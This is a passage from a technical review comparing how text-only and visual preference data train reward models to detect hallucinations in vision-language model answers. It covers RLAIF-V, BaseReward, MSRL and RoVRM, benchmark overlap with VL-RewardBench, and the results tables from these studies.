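For RLHF-V, a person who sees the picture corrects an error that a model made, for example by changing "three" to "two", so the two answers in the pair differ only where the model went wrong. Collecting these corrections is slow and expensive, and Yu and colleagues proposed collecting preferences from models as a next step.

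For RLAIF-V, a vision-language model checks the claims instead, for instance by answering "Are there three bicycles?" This produces far more data, but if the checking model makes the same mistake as the answer it is checking, the label will be wrong. The preference pair records only which answer was preferred, not the judgements on separate claims.

POVID starts from the correct sentence and adds an error, such as "and a cat sleeps beneath them." This shows where the error is with no extra work, but a reward model can learn to spot nearly all of these errors without the image.

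### Pairs of similar images

Kim and Yoon make that kind of shortcut impossible within each training pair. They look for two photographs that score as nearly identical under CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but as clearly different under DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. One such pair shows a monarch butterfly on orange flowers, facing left in one picture and right in the other. GPT-4o writes a question and an answer for each picture. Each answer is the chosen one for its own picture and the rejected one for the other.

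The loss shows why wording cannot help. Let d be the difference between the scores that a judge without images gives the two answers. It has to use the same d for both pictures, but the correct order is reversed, so its total Bradley-Terry loss is

−log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d)

For a judge that doesn't use the pictures, the loss is lowest when d = 0, where it equals 1.39. If that judge strongly prefers one answer, with d = 2, its loss is 2.25. A judge can get below 1.39 only by using the pictures.

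Kim and Yoon use the pairs to train an answering model directly, with a method called JoMPO, so they do not test a reward model. JoMPO applies direct preference optimisation to both pictures and also trains the model to give an answer the most reward with the matching picture, less with no picture and least with the contradictory one. They compare it with ordinary direct preference optimisation on their data, and with a version that uses a randomly cropped copy of the picture as the worse image. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in per cent, with published models trained on POVID and RLAIF-V for comparison.

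| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| POVID | 34.3 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |
| Paired data, ordinary method | 26.8 | 59.0 | 28.3 |
| Paired data, cropped images | 23.0 | 57.6 | 26.0 |
| Paired data, JoMPO | 20.8 | 58.9 | 12.3 |

The last three rows all use 5,000 examples from the same dataset, so the differences come from the training method. Contrasting two real pictures lowered the AMBER rate by 6.0 points compared with the ordinary method, with almost no change in coverage. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the version with cropped images had a slightly lower AMBER rate than JoMPO, at 23.4% against 24.1%. RLAIF-V also has a lower AMBER rate than JoMPO, but its model's descriptions include fewer of the objects in the picture.

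### Scoring every word

In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use more precise labels than M-HalDetect did, with a reward model that scores every token of an answer. They take human-written answers and captions for real photographs and have Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model, change one detail in each. If "A dog is chasing a ball" becomes "A cat is chasing a ball", only "cat" gets a bad label. The changes to captions cover eight types of error, including counts, colours, positions and written text. This produced more than a million wrong answers to questions and about 650,000 wrong captions.

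They trained a second reward model on the same data with one label per answer. The token-level model was slightly better at identifying wrong answers, with 83.1% accuracy against 81.1% when both used PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 88.2% against 86.7% when both used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy on single tokens was above 98%, but that figure means little because over 95% of tokens are correct. With PaliGemma, token labels raised accuracy on misidentified objects from 73.2% to 90.6%, but lowered it on spatial relations from 74.1% to 60.2% and on small objects from 79.0% to 75.0%. Whether "left" is wrong depends on where two objects are in the picture, and a label on that one word may not convey this.

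A further experiment supports the claim that judges need better access to the image. When Fu and colleagues left the projector unchanged and trained only the language model and the scoring layer, accuracy fell by 8.4 points on spatial relations, 5.8 on counting and 5.6 on matching attributes to objects, but did not change on simple visual attributes such as colour. Text-only training does not use the projector, so it could not produce the gain that comes from training it.

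Exact labels also help models and people correct answers. The token-level model flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V. When the researchers showed GPT-4V the flagged words, it revised 21 captions, and people judged 12 of them better and 2 worse. Without the flagged words, it revised 15, and people judged 2 better and 2 worse. Three human annotators took an average of 33 seconds to correct a caption when the flagged words were marked and 111 seconds when they were not.

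All the errors in the main test came from the same procedure as those in the training data, and a language model's edits can leave traces in the wording. The researchers did not train a version without images to check whether the model relied on such traces. They did have people examine the model's output on 100 image captions written by each of three other models. It missed between 8.7% and 10.5% at sentence level, so it does detect some natural errors.

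*HalLoc* (2025) also labels individual tokens and separates errors about objects, attributes, relationships and scenes. Its small detectors can run alongside a vision-language model and assign a hallucination probability to each word as the model generates it.

### Checking claims against parts of the picture

A precise label is of little use if the judge never examines the relevant part of the image. According to *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), many detectors measure only how strongly a word relates to the whole image. In an image divided into 100 patches, a word with a relevance of 0.01 in every patch has the same total as a word with 0.25 in each of four neighbouring patches, but only the second is likely to name an object in the image. The paper's detector examines individual patches and reaches up to 90% accuracy on single tokens.

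Other systems search the image with a separate object detector. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) searches for an object under several equivalent names. It treats a claim about a sofa as well supported if "sofa" and "couch" repeatedly lead the detector to the same region, and it removes object claims without enough support. It checks only whether objects are present. *OmniHallu* (2026) also checks attributes, relations and events. It splits a description into separate claims, checks the objects with an object detector, and has three vision-language models vote on the rest. The votes depend on how accurately the models perceive the image, and all three can make the same mistake.

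These systems verify answers and do not learn from preferences, but some reward models now use the same idea. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces Perceval, which extracts a response's claims about the image, checks each against the image and returns the false ones. The paper uses Perceval during reinforcement learning, where a single reward for the final answer cannot show which step went wrong. The Argos verifier in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) chooses scoring tools for each example and combines their results into one reward, which includes how accurately the response locates things in the image.

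### Judges that look before they decide

Generative reward models can also gather evidence by using tools. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to call tools while it judges, including one that crops and enlarges part of an image. Reinforcement learning first rewarded any reasonable attempt to use a tool, then rewarded correct verdicts, with a bonus if a tool call had succeeded.

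Accuracy on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench rose from 48.7% to 72.0%. This is limited evidence for visual tools, because the unified reward model of Wang, Zang and colleagues scored 78.4% in the same comparison without any, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general-purpose model, scored 71.3%. On a benchmark that Ding and colleagues designed for judges with tools, the model scored 46.1% without tools and 44.3% with them before training, and 59.2% without tools and 64.6% with them after training. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to judge. That benchmark also includes long documents and written instructions, for which the tools are not visual.

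Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, instead change the order of the judge's steps. They argue that a judge attends less to the image as it writes more text, yet gives its score at the end. Their judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its description, and finally evaluates and scores the answers. Without any training, this order raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning, with 500 examples of each.

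When the researchers supplied blank or unrelated images, the untrained judge's accuracy fell close to chance, so it was using the pictures. But in image editing the answers are pictures too, which leaves little wording to exploit. After reinforcement learning, the judge reached 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, though that benchmark doesn't measure how well a judge detects hallucinations in written answers. Like MSRL, the method depends on the judge describing the image accurately.

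### A small reward model that works during writing

Most reward models score an answer once it is complete. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses one to intervene while the model is still writing the answer. The researchers, a separate group from those behind BaseReward and DT2IT-MRM, divided LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 photographs into short phrases. They found that hallucinations were most common at the start of a phrase, where the model has to choose what to mention next.

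The training labels come from the answering model. The researchers collect phrases written under normal and misleading conditions, such as with a noisy image, then ask the model whether each phrase fits the clean image and how confident it is. They use the answers to train a version of CLIP that turns the image and a phrase into two vectors and uses their cosine similarity as the reward. They weight each pair of phrases, one supported and one hallucinated, in proportion to the product of the two confidences, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of 0.72.

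When a new phrase scores below a threshold, the system tries up to five different opening words. If none is good enough, it penalises words that the model would also predict from a distorted image. The table compares the reward model's hallucination detection with that of OpenCLIP, the model it started from.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER HalDet | OpenCLIP | 75.0% | 80.7% | 89.2% | 84.7% |
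| AMBER HalDet | Phase-wise reward model | 80.5% | 88.9% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| M-HalDetect | OpenCLIP | 68.9% | 80.4% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| M-HalDetect | Phase-wise reward model | 72.0% | 87.8% | 76.5% | 81.7% |

Precision is the share of the model's positive verdicts that are right, recall is the share of actual positives that it finds, and F1 combines the two. These detection scores need caution. Under the usual definitions, accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of a test is positive. For AMBER HalDet, OpenCLIP's scores imply a share of 78% and the new model's imply 87%, although both models should have been scored on the same test. If either share is right, a detector that always gave the more common verdict would be about as accurate as these models.

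The effect on the answers is clearer. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 20.1%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. Training on RLAIF-V still did better, at 16.0% and 50.2%. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B, coverage dropped by more than ten points, so some of the reduction came from the model saying less. The method is also slow. At its strictest setting, it took about four times as long as M3ID, which also intervenes during writing. Even so, Zhang and colleagues obtained a useful visual signal without human labels by asking a model about one short phrase at a time.

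### The reply that captions are text too

Those who favour text data point out that visual labels are costly and scarce, while text preferences are plentiful. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison, so matching MSRL's 400,000 text pairs would cost $120,000. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because Fu and colleagues had a text-only model write their errors, and Kim and Yoon needed only 5,000 largely automated pairs. But both methods depend on earlier visual work. Fu and colleagues relied on people who had described the photographs, and Kim and Yoon relied on GPT-4o.

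The other part of the reply is that a caption turns a picture into text, so a model that has learned to compare claims with written evidence can judge answers about images. Good evidence supports this when the text contains the right facts. On MMHal-Bench, for example, GPT-4 judges responses using a human-written answer to each question, and its judgments usually match people's.

By contrast, Gunjal and colleagues found that GPT-4 often missed hallucinations and penalised correct statements when it graded detailed descriptions of images that it knew only through captions and object locations. A description can mention anything in the image, including details that the captions omit. Similarly, in the merging experiments of Li, Lin and colleagues, a text reward model that read a description of each image did much worse than merged models that received the image.

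Another weakness of the reply is that captions, unlike text-only preference data, have to be written from the image by a person or a model. A reward model can learn from text how to compare a claim with a description, but the description has to come from the image.

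## Does text-only data teach a model to recognise visual hallucinations?

The most direct test is to train a reward model on text preferences alone and evaluate it on answers about images. Zhang and colleagues did this for BaseReward, published in September 2025. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a scoring layer, on one preference dataset at a time and reported detailed results for three visual and four text-only datasets. One of the text-only sets, Ultra-Hard, contains the UltraFeedback pairs with the largest differences in grade, so it shares a source with RoVRM's text data.

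In the table, the hallucination scores come from VL-RewardBench and the other three columns from Multimodal RewardBench. The first row gives results for the same vision-language model without preference training, prompted to name the better answer.

| Training data | Pairs | Hallucination | Overall | Safety | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.3% | – | 77.6% | 77.7% |
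| RLAIF-V (visual) | 83,000 | 92.4% | 65.3% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| MMPR (visual) | 2 million | 95.5% | 69.8% | 97.7% | 84.0% |
| R1-Reward's data (visual) | 200,000 | 78.4% | 61.7% or 67.9% | 38.2% | 84.1% |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 65,000 | 60.4% | 70.1% | 94.7% | 83.0% |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 57.6% | 71.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 62.6% | 68.4% | 60.2% | 85.8% |
| Mixed text sources | 63,000 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 82.5% | 83.8% |

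(The paper gives two different overall figures for R1-Reward's data.)

Models trained on text-only preference data scored 57.6% to 62.6% on hallucination pairs, while those trained on visual data scored 78.4% to 95.5%. The untrained model scored 58.3%, and each score has a margin of error of about four points, so training on text preferences left the score roughly unchanged. On Multimodal RewardBench, the same text-trained models did as well as the visually trained ones or better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text preferences came close to the 72% scored by the best judges Yasunaga and colleagues tested when they released that benchmark in February 2025.

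Training on images does not guarantee good results. Two other visual datasets, MMIF and Omni-Align, gave average scores of 43.2% and 46.0% across VL-RewardBench's three groups, below the 55.1% to 65.6% from the four text-only sets. Adding text to good visual data did not raise hallucination accuracy either. The final BaseReward model, which was trained on all seven datasets in the table (2.8 million pairs), scored 92.2% on hallucination pairs, while a model trained on MMPR alone scored 95.5%.

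### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Zhang and colleagues credit the strong results on Multimodal RewardBench to the large amount of safety and mathematics content in text datasets. Their breakdown only partly supports this. Text-only training raised mathematics accuracy from 65.9% for the untrained model to between 72.8% and 76.7%, but training on MMPR raised it to 75.1% and training on R1-Reward's data raised it to 79.0%. On safety, training on MMPR gave better results than training on any of the four text-only datasets.

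The text-only sets lead RLAIF-V and MMPR more consistently on general preference, where they scored 57.3% to 65.6%. RLAIF-V scored 49.2% and MMPR 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. So a reward model can be excellent at judging hallucination pairs but unable to tell which of two answers people prefer. RLAIF-V's labels reflect whether each claim fits the picture, so they teach little about tone, relevance or how much detail people want, all of which text preferences cover.

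The safety scores need particular caution. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues used the same method to train scoring layers for Qwen3-VL models of different sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on safety and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. They traced the difference to the smaller model's tendency to favour short answers and the larger model's tendency to favour long ones. A high safety score on this benchmark may therefore reflect a length preference that happens to match the labels, and R1-Reward's 38.2% may reflect the opposite preference.

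The scores on visual question answering are weak evidence for text data. Although these questions require the image, the models could already judge the answers well before training. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.7%, and Li and colleagues got 89.2% from an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B by checking which answer it gave the higher probability. The same untrained model scored only 52.2% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. Answers in the question-answering group are a few words long, so the judge has a single fact to check. The median answer in VL-RewardBench has 99 words, and one false detail among them may hardly affect the score.

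Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that Multimodal RewardBench scores reveal little about how well a model detects hallucinations. They made training pairs by altering details in captions, then split the pairs by whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, detected the change. They trained a scoring layer on each part. The two layers scored almost the same on the benchmark's general, knowledge and reasoning questions (59.7% and 60.3%), but differed more on hallucination pairs (72.0% and 78.4%).

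### Where the hallucination pairs come from

RLAIF-V's 92.4% is not strong evidence for visual data because the test is not independent of the training data. Li and colleagues drew VL-RewardBench's 749 hallucination pairs from the existing datasets POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. They started with every pair from these datasets, along with general pairs from VLFeedback and WildVision. After the filtering and human checks described earlier, 932 general and hallucination pairs remained.

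A model trained on RLAIF-V has therefore been trained on data from one of the test's sources. R1-Reward's training data includes pairs from two other sources, RLHF-V and VLFeedback. The human check improved the labels but did not reduce this overlap.

In October 2026, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, by Li and colleagues, searched for near-identical images and identical prompts and found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the released benchmark overlapped with RLAIF-V. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, while models that had never seen it scored 60% to 64%. The lead disappeared on the remaining 921 pairs, where a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 72.7% and one that had learned only from altered captions scored 74.7%.

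That comparison is between two kinds of visual data, because altered captions still describe an image. It shows that familiarity can account for RLAIF-V's lead over other visual training, but RLAIF-V's lead over text-only training is much larger. To estimate how much of that larger lead familiarity could explain, suppose all 326 overlapping pairs are in the hallucination group and the model trained on RLAIF-V got every one right. To reach 92.4% on the group's 749 pairs, it would still need to get 366 of the other 423 right, or 87%.

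This estimate may be too generous, because BaseReward's hallucination group seems to be smaller than the official one, which has 749 pairs. The final model's reported score of 92.19% matches 413 correct out of 448, but no whole number out of 749. Its three group scores and its overall score of 82.16% exactly fit groups of 448, 484 and 318 pairs, so BaseReward probably put about 300 of the official hallucination pairs in another group. If the single-dataset tests used the same grouping, the worst case for RLAIF-V on unfamiliar pairs falls from 87% to 72%.

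Even 72% is higher than the best text-only model's 62.6%, so overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the remaining pairs still resemble RLAIF-V's in other ways, such as how the answers were written, so the true advantage of visual data could be much smaller than the 30 points in the table. The audit did not cover MMPR, whose 95.5% could be inflated in the same way.

The altered captions test visual data more cleanly, since Li and colleagues found no images or prompts shared between this data and VL-RewardBench. They took human-written captions from the web and changed details such as colours, numbers and positions, so that a red fence might become a blue one. They also made some rejected captions by shuffling sentences or borrowing text from another image's caption. They froze the whole vision-language model and trained only a linear scoring layer to prefer the original caption.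 On the hallucination pairs, this layer scored 76.2%, 77.4% and 76.5% with the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Choosing the answer to which the untrained model assigned the higher probability scored 59.8%, 52.2% and 55.4%.

Training changed only the scoring layer, which has just a few thousand weights, so the frozen model must already have contained the information needed to catch these hallucinations. The layer learned to use that information in its score. Text-only training adjusts far more weights, but none of its preference pairs has a label that depends on an image.

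The untrained models might do better with a good prompt, as Qwen3-VL-8B did in Ding and colleagues' tests. Some alterations, such as shuffled sentences, can also be recognised without the image, so repeating the test without the images would help show how much the scoring layer relied on them.

### What MSRL's hallucination scores show

MSRL trains on text preferences first, then on captions and images. Wang and colleagues report how leaving out a stage changes the results on each group of VL-RewardBench pairs, which allows a different test. The baselines are generative reward models trained only on multimodal preferences.

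| Model | Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Baseline | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% |
| 8B | Full MSRL | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| 8B | Without the text stage | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| 8B | Without the last multimodal stage | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% |
| 4B | Baseline | 56.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| 4B | Full MSRL | 62.4% | 80.5% | 66.3% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the full method's small gain on hallucinations is about 28 more correct pairs out of 749. Leaving out the text stage lowered scores much more on general requests (12.7 points) than on hallucinations (4.8 points).

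The hallucination gain also depended on combining text with images. Without the text stage, accuracy was 1.1 points below the baseline. Without the last multimodal stage, it was only 0.1 points above the baseline, even though this version had seen images during distillation. This pattern would make sense if the text stage teaches the model to reason about which answer is better and the last stage teaches it to use the picture in that reasoning. But the differences are small enough that repeating the experiment could give a different pattern.

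The 4-billion-parameter model's results show why one should not rely on a single run. Its accuracy rose by 15.1 points on hallucinations but only 5.8 on general requests. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the reverse pattern and ended up less accurate on hallucinations than the smaller model.

The smaller model may have gained more because its baseline was 9.1 points lower, though that does not explain why it overtook the larger one. It may also have benefited more from GPT-5's captions, which MSRL uses to teach the model to describe an image before judging. In that case, much of the gain would come from visual information rather than text preferences. Wang and colleagues report the effect of removing stages only for the 8-billion-parameter model, so we cannot tell how much the text stage contributed to the 15.1 points. Chance differences between training runs could also account for some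 of the gain.

Averaged over the two sizes, MSRL gained 9.4 points on hallucinations and 12.0 on general requests. This suggests that text can help with hallucinations in a model that also receives visual training, which BaseReward's text-only experiments could not show. The results therefore do not support a strict rule that text training improves everything except hallucination detection.

### Learning from a few thousand visual pairs

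If text supplies most of what a reward model needs, a small amount of visual data should supply the rest. In the RoVRM experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the number of visual pairs used after text training from zero to 40,000. They used the reward models for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, repeated each run with three random seeds, and evaluated the answers on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench.

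A reward model trained on text and then on 5,000 visual pairs performed comparably to the ordinary reward model trained on all 83,000 visual pairs, with 94% less visual preference data.

The results were worse without visual pairs, especially in reinforcement learning, likely because best-of-n sampling limits the damage a poor reward model can do. In reinforcement learning, a reward model that fails to detect that an object is missing from the picture may repeatedly reward fluent descriptions of that object.

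The comparison lacks an important baseline, an ordinary reward model trained on only 5,000 visual pairs. It compares 5,000 visual pairs plus text with 83,000 visual pairs alone, but the 5,000 pairs might have come close without the text. The shortcut experiments described earlier suggest this is possible, since cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by only half a point. MMHal-Bench is also small, and LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness more than hallucination, so hallucination rates could still differ despite the "comparable" results.

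Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with MSRL, where 5,000 multimodal examples in the last stage already brought substantial gains and increasing the number to 20,000 added less. The scoring layer trained on altered captions also needed only thousands of pairs. If the vision-language model already represents what is in the picture, the reward model may need relatively few examples to learn that the picture should affect the score.

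### How well current judges detect hallucinations

The following scores are for VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs and are consistent with the official group of 749 pairs. Wang and colleagues report the scores for MSRL, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports those for Skywork-VL Reward and for VL-MDR, a reward model it introduces that scores an answer on several separate criteria.

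| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General-purpose model | 67.6% |
| VL-MDR, 7B | Reward model | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | General-purpose model | 76.5% |
| MSRL, 8B | Reward model with text training | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose model | 78.9% |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 7B | Reward model | 79.8% |
| MSRL, 4B | Reward model with text training | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, frozen, with a scoring layer | Reward model trained on altered captions | 81.0% |

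The best results lie within a few points of each other, whether or not the judge was trained on text preferences. Gemini 3 Pro's 78.9% dates from March 2026, and stronger general-purpose models have appeared since, so it is not the limit of what such models can do. Gemini 3 Pro led the 8-billion-parameter MSRL by 10.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench (91.1% against 80.5%), but by only 0.7 points on the hallucination pairs.

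Disagreement over labels may explain some of the remaining errors. When several annotators labelled the same 100 pairs from VL-RewardBench, their agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Some published scores are much higher. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 93.08% for a reward model that writes its own evaluation criteria before judging, and BaseReward's final model scores 92.19%. Neither percentage is possible with 749 pairs, but 93.08% equals 417 out of 448. Both models were probably scored on the smaller group, so their scores do not belong in the table above.

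Overall accuracy is safer to compare because regrouping the pairs does not change it. BaseReward scored 82.2% overall, *Rationale Matters* 75.2% and Skywork-VL Reward 73.0%. In DT2IT-MRM, Zhang and colleagues reached 83.5% after removing overlapping data from their training set. They also trained on cleaned versions of RLAIF-V and POVID, so their model still learned from the kinds of pairs used in the test.

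Differences in testing can affect scores more than differences between judges. Wang and colleagues measured 52.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B on hallucination pairs, while Ding and colleagues measured 71.3% for the same model. This 19-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and any judge in the table.

A high benchmark score also does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues used their scoring layers to pick the best of 16 captions for each photograph. A layer with 76.9% accuracy on the hallucination pairs did not beat the answering model's usual caption. Another layer, trained on correct and incorrect outputs from the answering models, had only 68.8% accuracy on those pairs but lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object by 5.1 points. This second layer had an advantage, because the program that checked captions for its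 training labels also measured the result. Still, picking the most truthful of 16 similar captions is a different task from spotting the error in a benchmark pair.

### Which part of judging transfers

Visual judging involves perceiving what an image shows and reasoning about what that means for the answers. Li and colleagues, who created VL-RewardBench, concluded that perception is the main weakness. GPT-4o mini, for example, misjudged 67.9% of pairs about whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But they selected the perception pairs because small models got them wrong and did not filter the reasoning pairs this way, so some of the difference comes from how they built the test.

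Captions separate the two steps better. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced every image in VL-RewardBench with a description by GPT-5. Versions of MSRL trained only on text and captions scored 73.8% to 75.5% on this test, close to the finished model's 75.9% with images. In the merging experiments, ordinary text reward models scored below 50% with descriptions by the weaker Llama-3.2-Vision. The judges differed as well as the descriptions, but the contrast suggests that a judge trained on text can do well when another model describes the images accurately.

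The skills that transfer from text-only data are those for weighing evidence once it is available, such as preferring answers that express uncertainty, detecting contradictions with a description, and marking down unsupported claims. These skills account for much of the gain on general requests, and they can reduce hallucinations when the model is also trained on images.

Text-only data does not teach a reward model to check an answer against the picture. A few thousand visual pairs may be enough to teach this, provided the model can already make out the relevant details.

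## How the amount, source and order of text data change the result

If text-only preference data improves a reward model's general judgement, adding more should improve it further. The two main experiments that tested this produced conflicting results, although largely the same group ran both.

For RoVRM, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 selected text samples, each time with 20,000 caption-based samples and three random seeds. The models trained on 20,000 text samples did better than those trained on 40,000. In a similar test of caption-based data, 10,000 samples worked best.

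For MSRL, Wang and colleagues found instead that accuracy on VL-RewardBench kept rising as they added text pairs, up to the full 400,000. This held for models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models gained more.

### Why more text helped MSRL but not RoVRM

Part of the conflict comes from what each paper counts as a sample. RoVRM's selection step processed about 58,000 text samples, which is close to UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts and far below its 340,000 pairs. A RoVRM sample is therefore probably a prompt with its four graded answers, which give up to six pairs. Its 20,000 samples could then contain up to 120,000 pairs, and MSRL's 400,000 pairs would be about three times as many rather than twenty times.

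The way text samples are selected also matters. RoVRM takes the samples with the best scores first, so increasing the number from 20,000 to 40,000 adds only samples that the method rated as worse preparation than the first 20,000. MSRL draws its 400,000 pairs at random from a pool of about a million, so their average quality stays the same as the number grows.

The RoVRM experiment measured helpfulness on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Instruct, while the MSRL experiment measured average accuracy on VL-RewardBench. Neither experiment shows how the amount of text affects hallucinations in particular.

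Even so, the training methods may respond differently to more text, and two other projects help narrow down why. For BaseReward, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 300,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on Ultra-Hard, a subset of the 63,000 pairs with the largest differences in grade. Flex-Judge, described earlier, learned from only about 1,000 written judgements because more text made it worse at multimodal judging.

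| Reward model | Output | Main training on text | Base model | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoVRM | Score | Supervised | LLaVA-1.5 | Worse beyond 20,000 samples |
| BaseReward | Score | Supervised | Qwen2.5-VL | Little change from 63,000 to 300,000 pairs |
| Flex-Judge | Written reasoning | Supervised | Qwen2.5-VL | Worse at multimodal judging |
| MSRL | Written reasoning | Reinforcement learning | InternVL3.5 | Better up to 400,000 pairs |

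Reinforcement learning is the best remaining candidate to explain MSRL's result. BaseReward and Flex-Judge also used newer base models but gained little or nothing from more text, so a newer base model is not enough to explain it. Flex-Judge also reasons in writing, so written reasoning is not enough either.

There are plausible reasons why MSRL would tolerate more text. When all eight of its judgements on a pair are right, the pair provides no training signal, so easy text pairs hardly change the model. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair that a scoring model already ranks correctly with 95% confidence still produces a gradient on the scores a tenth as large as a pair with equal scores does. Over hundreds of thousands of pairs, this may make the model fit features peculiar to text. RoVRM's learning rate in the text phase was also twenty times the rate MSRL used for reinforcement learning.

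The four projects also used different data, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation. Training a scoring model and a reasoning model on the same 400,000 text pairs would test that explanation directly. MSRL trained its discriminative baseline only on multimodal data, so that baseline does not provide this test.

### Which text datasets help

The size of a text dataset is a poor predictor of its usefulness. The table shows results for reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on one text dataset each. The VL-RewardBench figures are averages over its three groups of pairs.

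| Text dataset | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 348,000 | 35.9% | 68.2% |
| Olmo-2 | 378,000 | 59.8% | 80.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 300,000 | 57.1% | 82.3% |
| Ultra-Hard | 63,000 | 56.1% | 82.3% |
| Tulu-3 | 65,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% |
| Mixed sources | 63,000 | 65.6% | 84.7% |

SHP, whose preferences are inferred from Reddit votes, is the second largest set and gave by far the worst results. Without any preference training, the same vision-language model averaged 53.1% on VL-RewardBench when prompted to judge, so training on SHP appears to have made it worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the data lacks variety or quality. The best results came from one of the smallest sets, a mixture of sources that includes WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

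Ultra-Hard has about a fifth as many pairs as the full UltraFeedback set, but it matched the full set on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and came within a point of it on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only Ultra-Hard for their final model.

These averages include a lot besides hallucinations. For RoVRM, Wang and colleagues compared text datasets by the hallucinations in the resulting answers. They used a preference dataset from the Alpaca project, Anthropic's Helpful dataset, UltraFeedback, and all three combined, applying their selection method each time. The table gives AMBER results in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the dataset sizes before selection.

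| Text data | Pairs | Hallucination rate, best-of-8 | Hallucination rate, reinforcement learning | Coverage, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 49.1 |
| Alpaca | 10,000 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 46.8 |
| Helpful | 44,000 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 49.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 48.2 |
| All three | 394,000 | 26.4 | 21.0 | 44.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that each dataset made the reward model more robust, but their results for Helpful do not support this. Helpful looked almost as good as Alpaca with best-of-8 sampling, but after reinforcement learning the hallucination rate was 32.7% with Helpful, compared with 29.1% for the reward model without text data. The 3.6-point rise is close to the margin of error, but the win rate on MM-Instruct also fell, from 51.1% to 47.0%. Helpful may have made no real difference after reinforcement learning, but there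 is no sign that it helped.

They suggest that Helpful focuses too narrowly on helpfulness to capture other preferences, and that UltraFeedback did best because it is larger. Size cannot be the only reason, since Alpaca has less than a quarter of Helpful's pairs and did at least as well on hallucinations. The criteria behind the labels may matter more, since UltraFeedback's include truthfulness and honesty.

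Combining the datasets gave the lowest hallucination rate after reinforcement learning, 21.0%, but coverage fell to 44.1%, so some of the reduction came from less complete responses. With best-of-8 sampling, the combination did worse than UltraFeedback alone. Wang and colleagues decided against combining the datasets because the gains were small and inconsistent and the extra data required more processing.

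### Selected, random and complete data

In the earlier best-of-8 results, optimal transport did better than other ways of comparing gradients. The results after reinforcement learning provide a second comparison. All figures are AMBER hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Text and caption data | Best-of-8 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| All of it | 25.1% | 32.2% |
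| Random selection | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Euclidean (L2) distance | 27.9% | 26.0% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 26.4% | 28.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Optimal transport | 23.9% | 23.4% |

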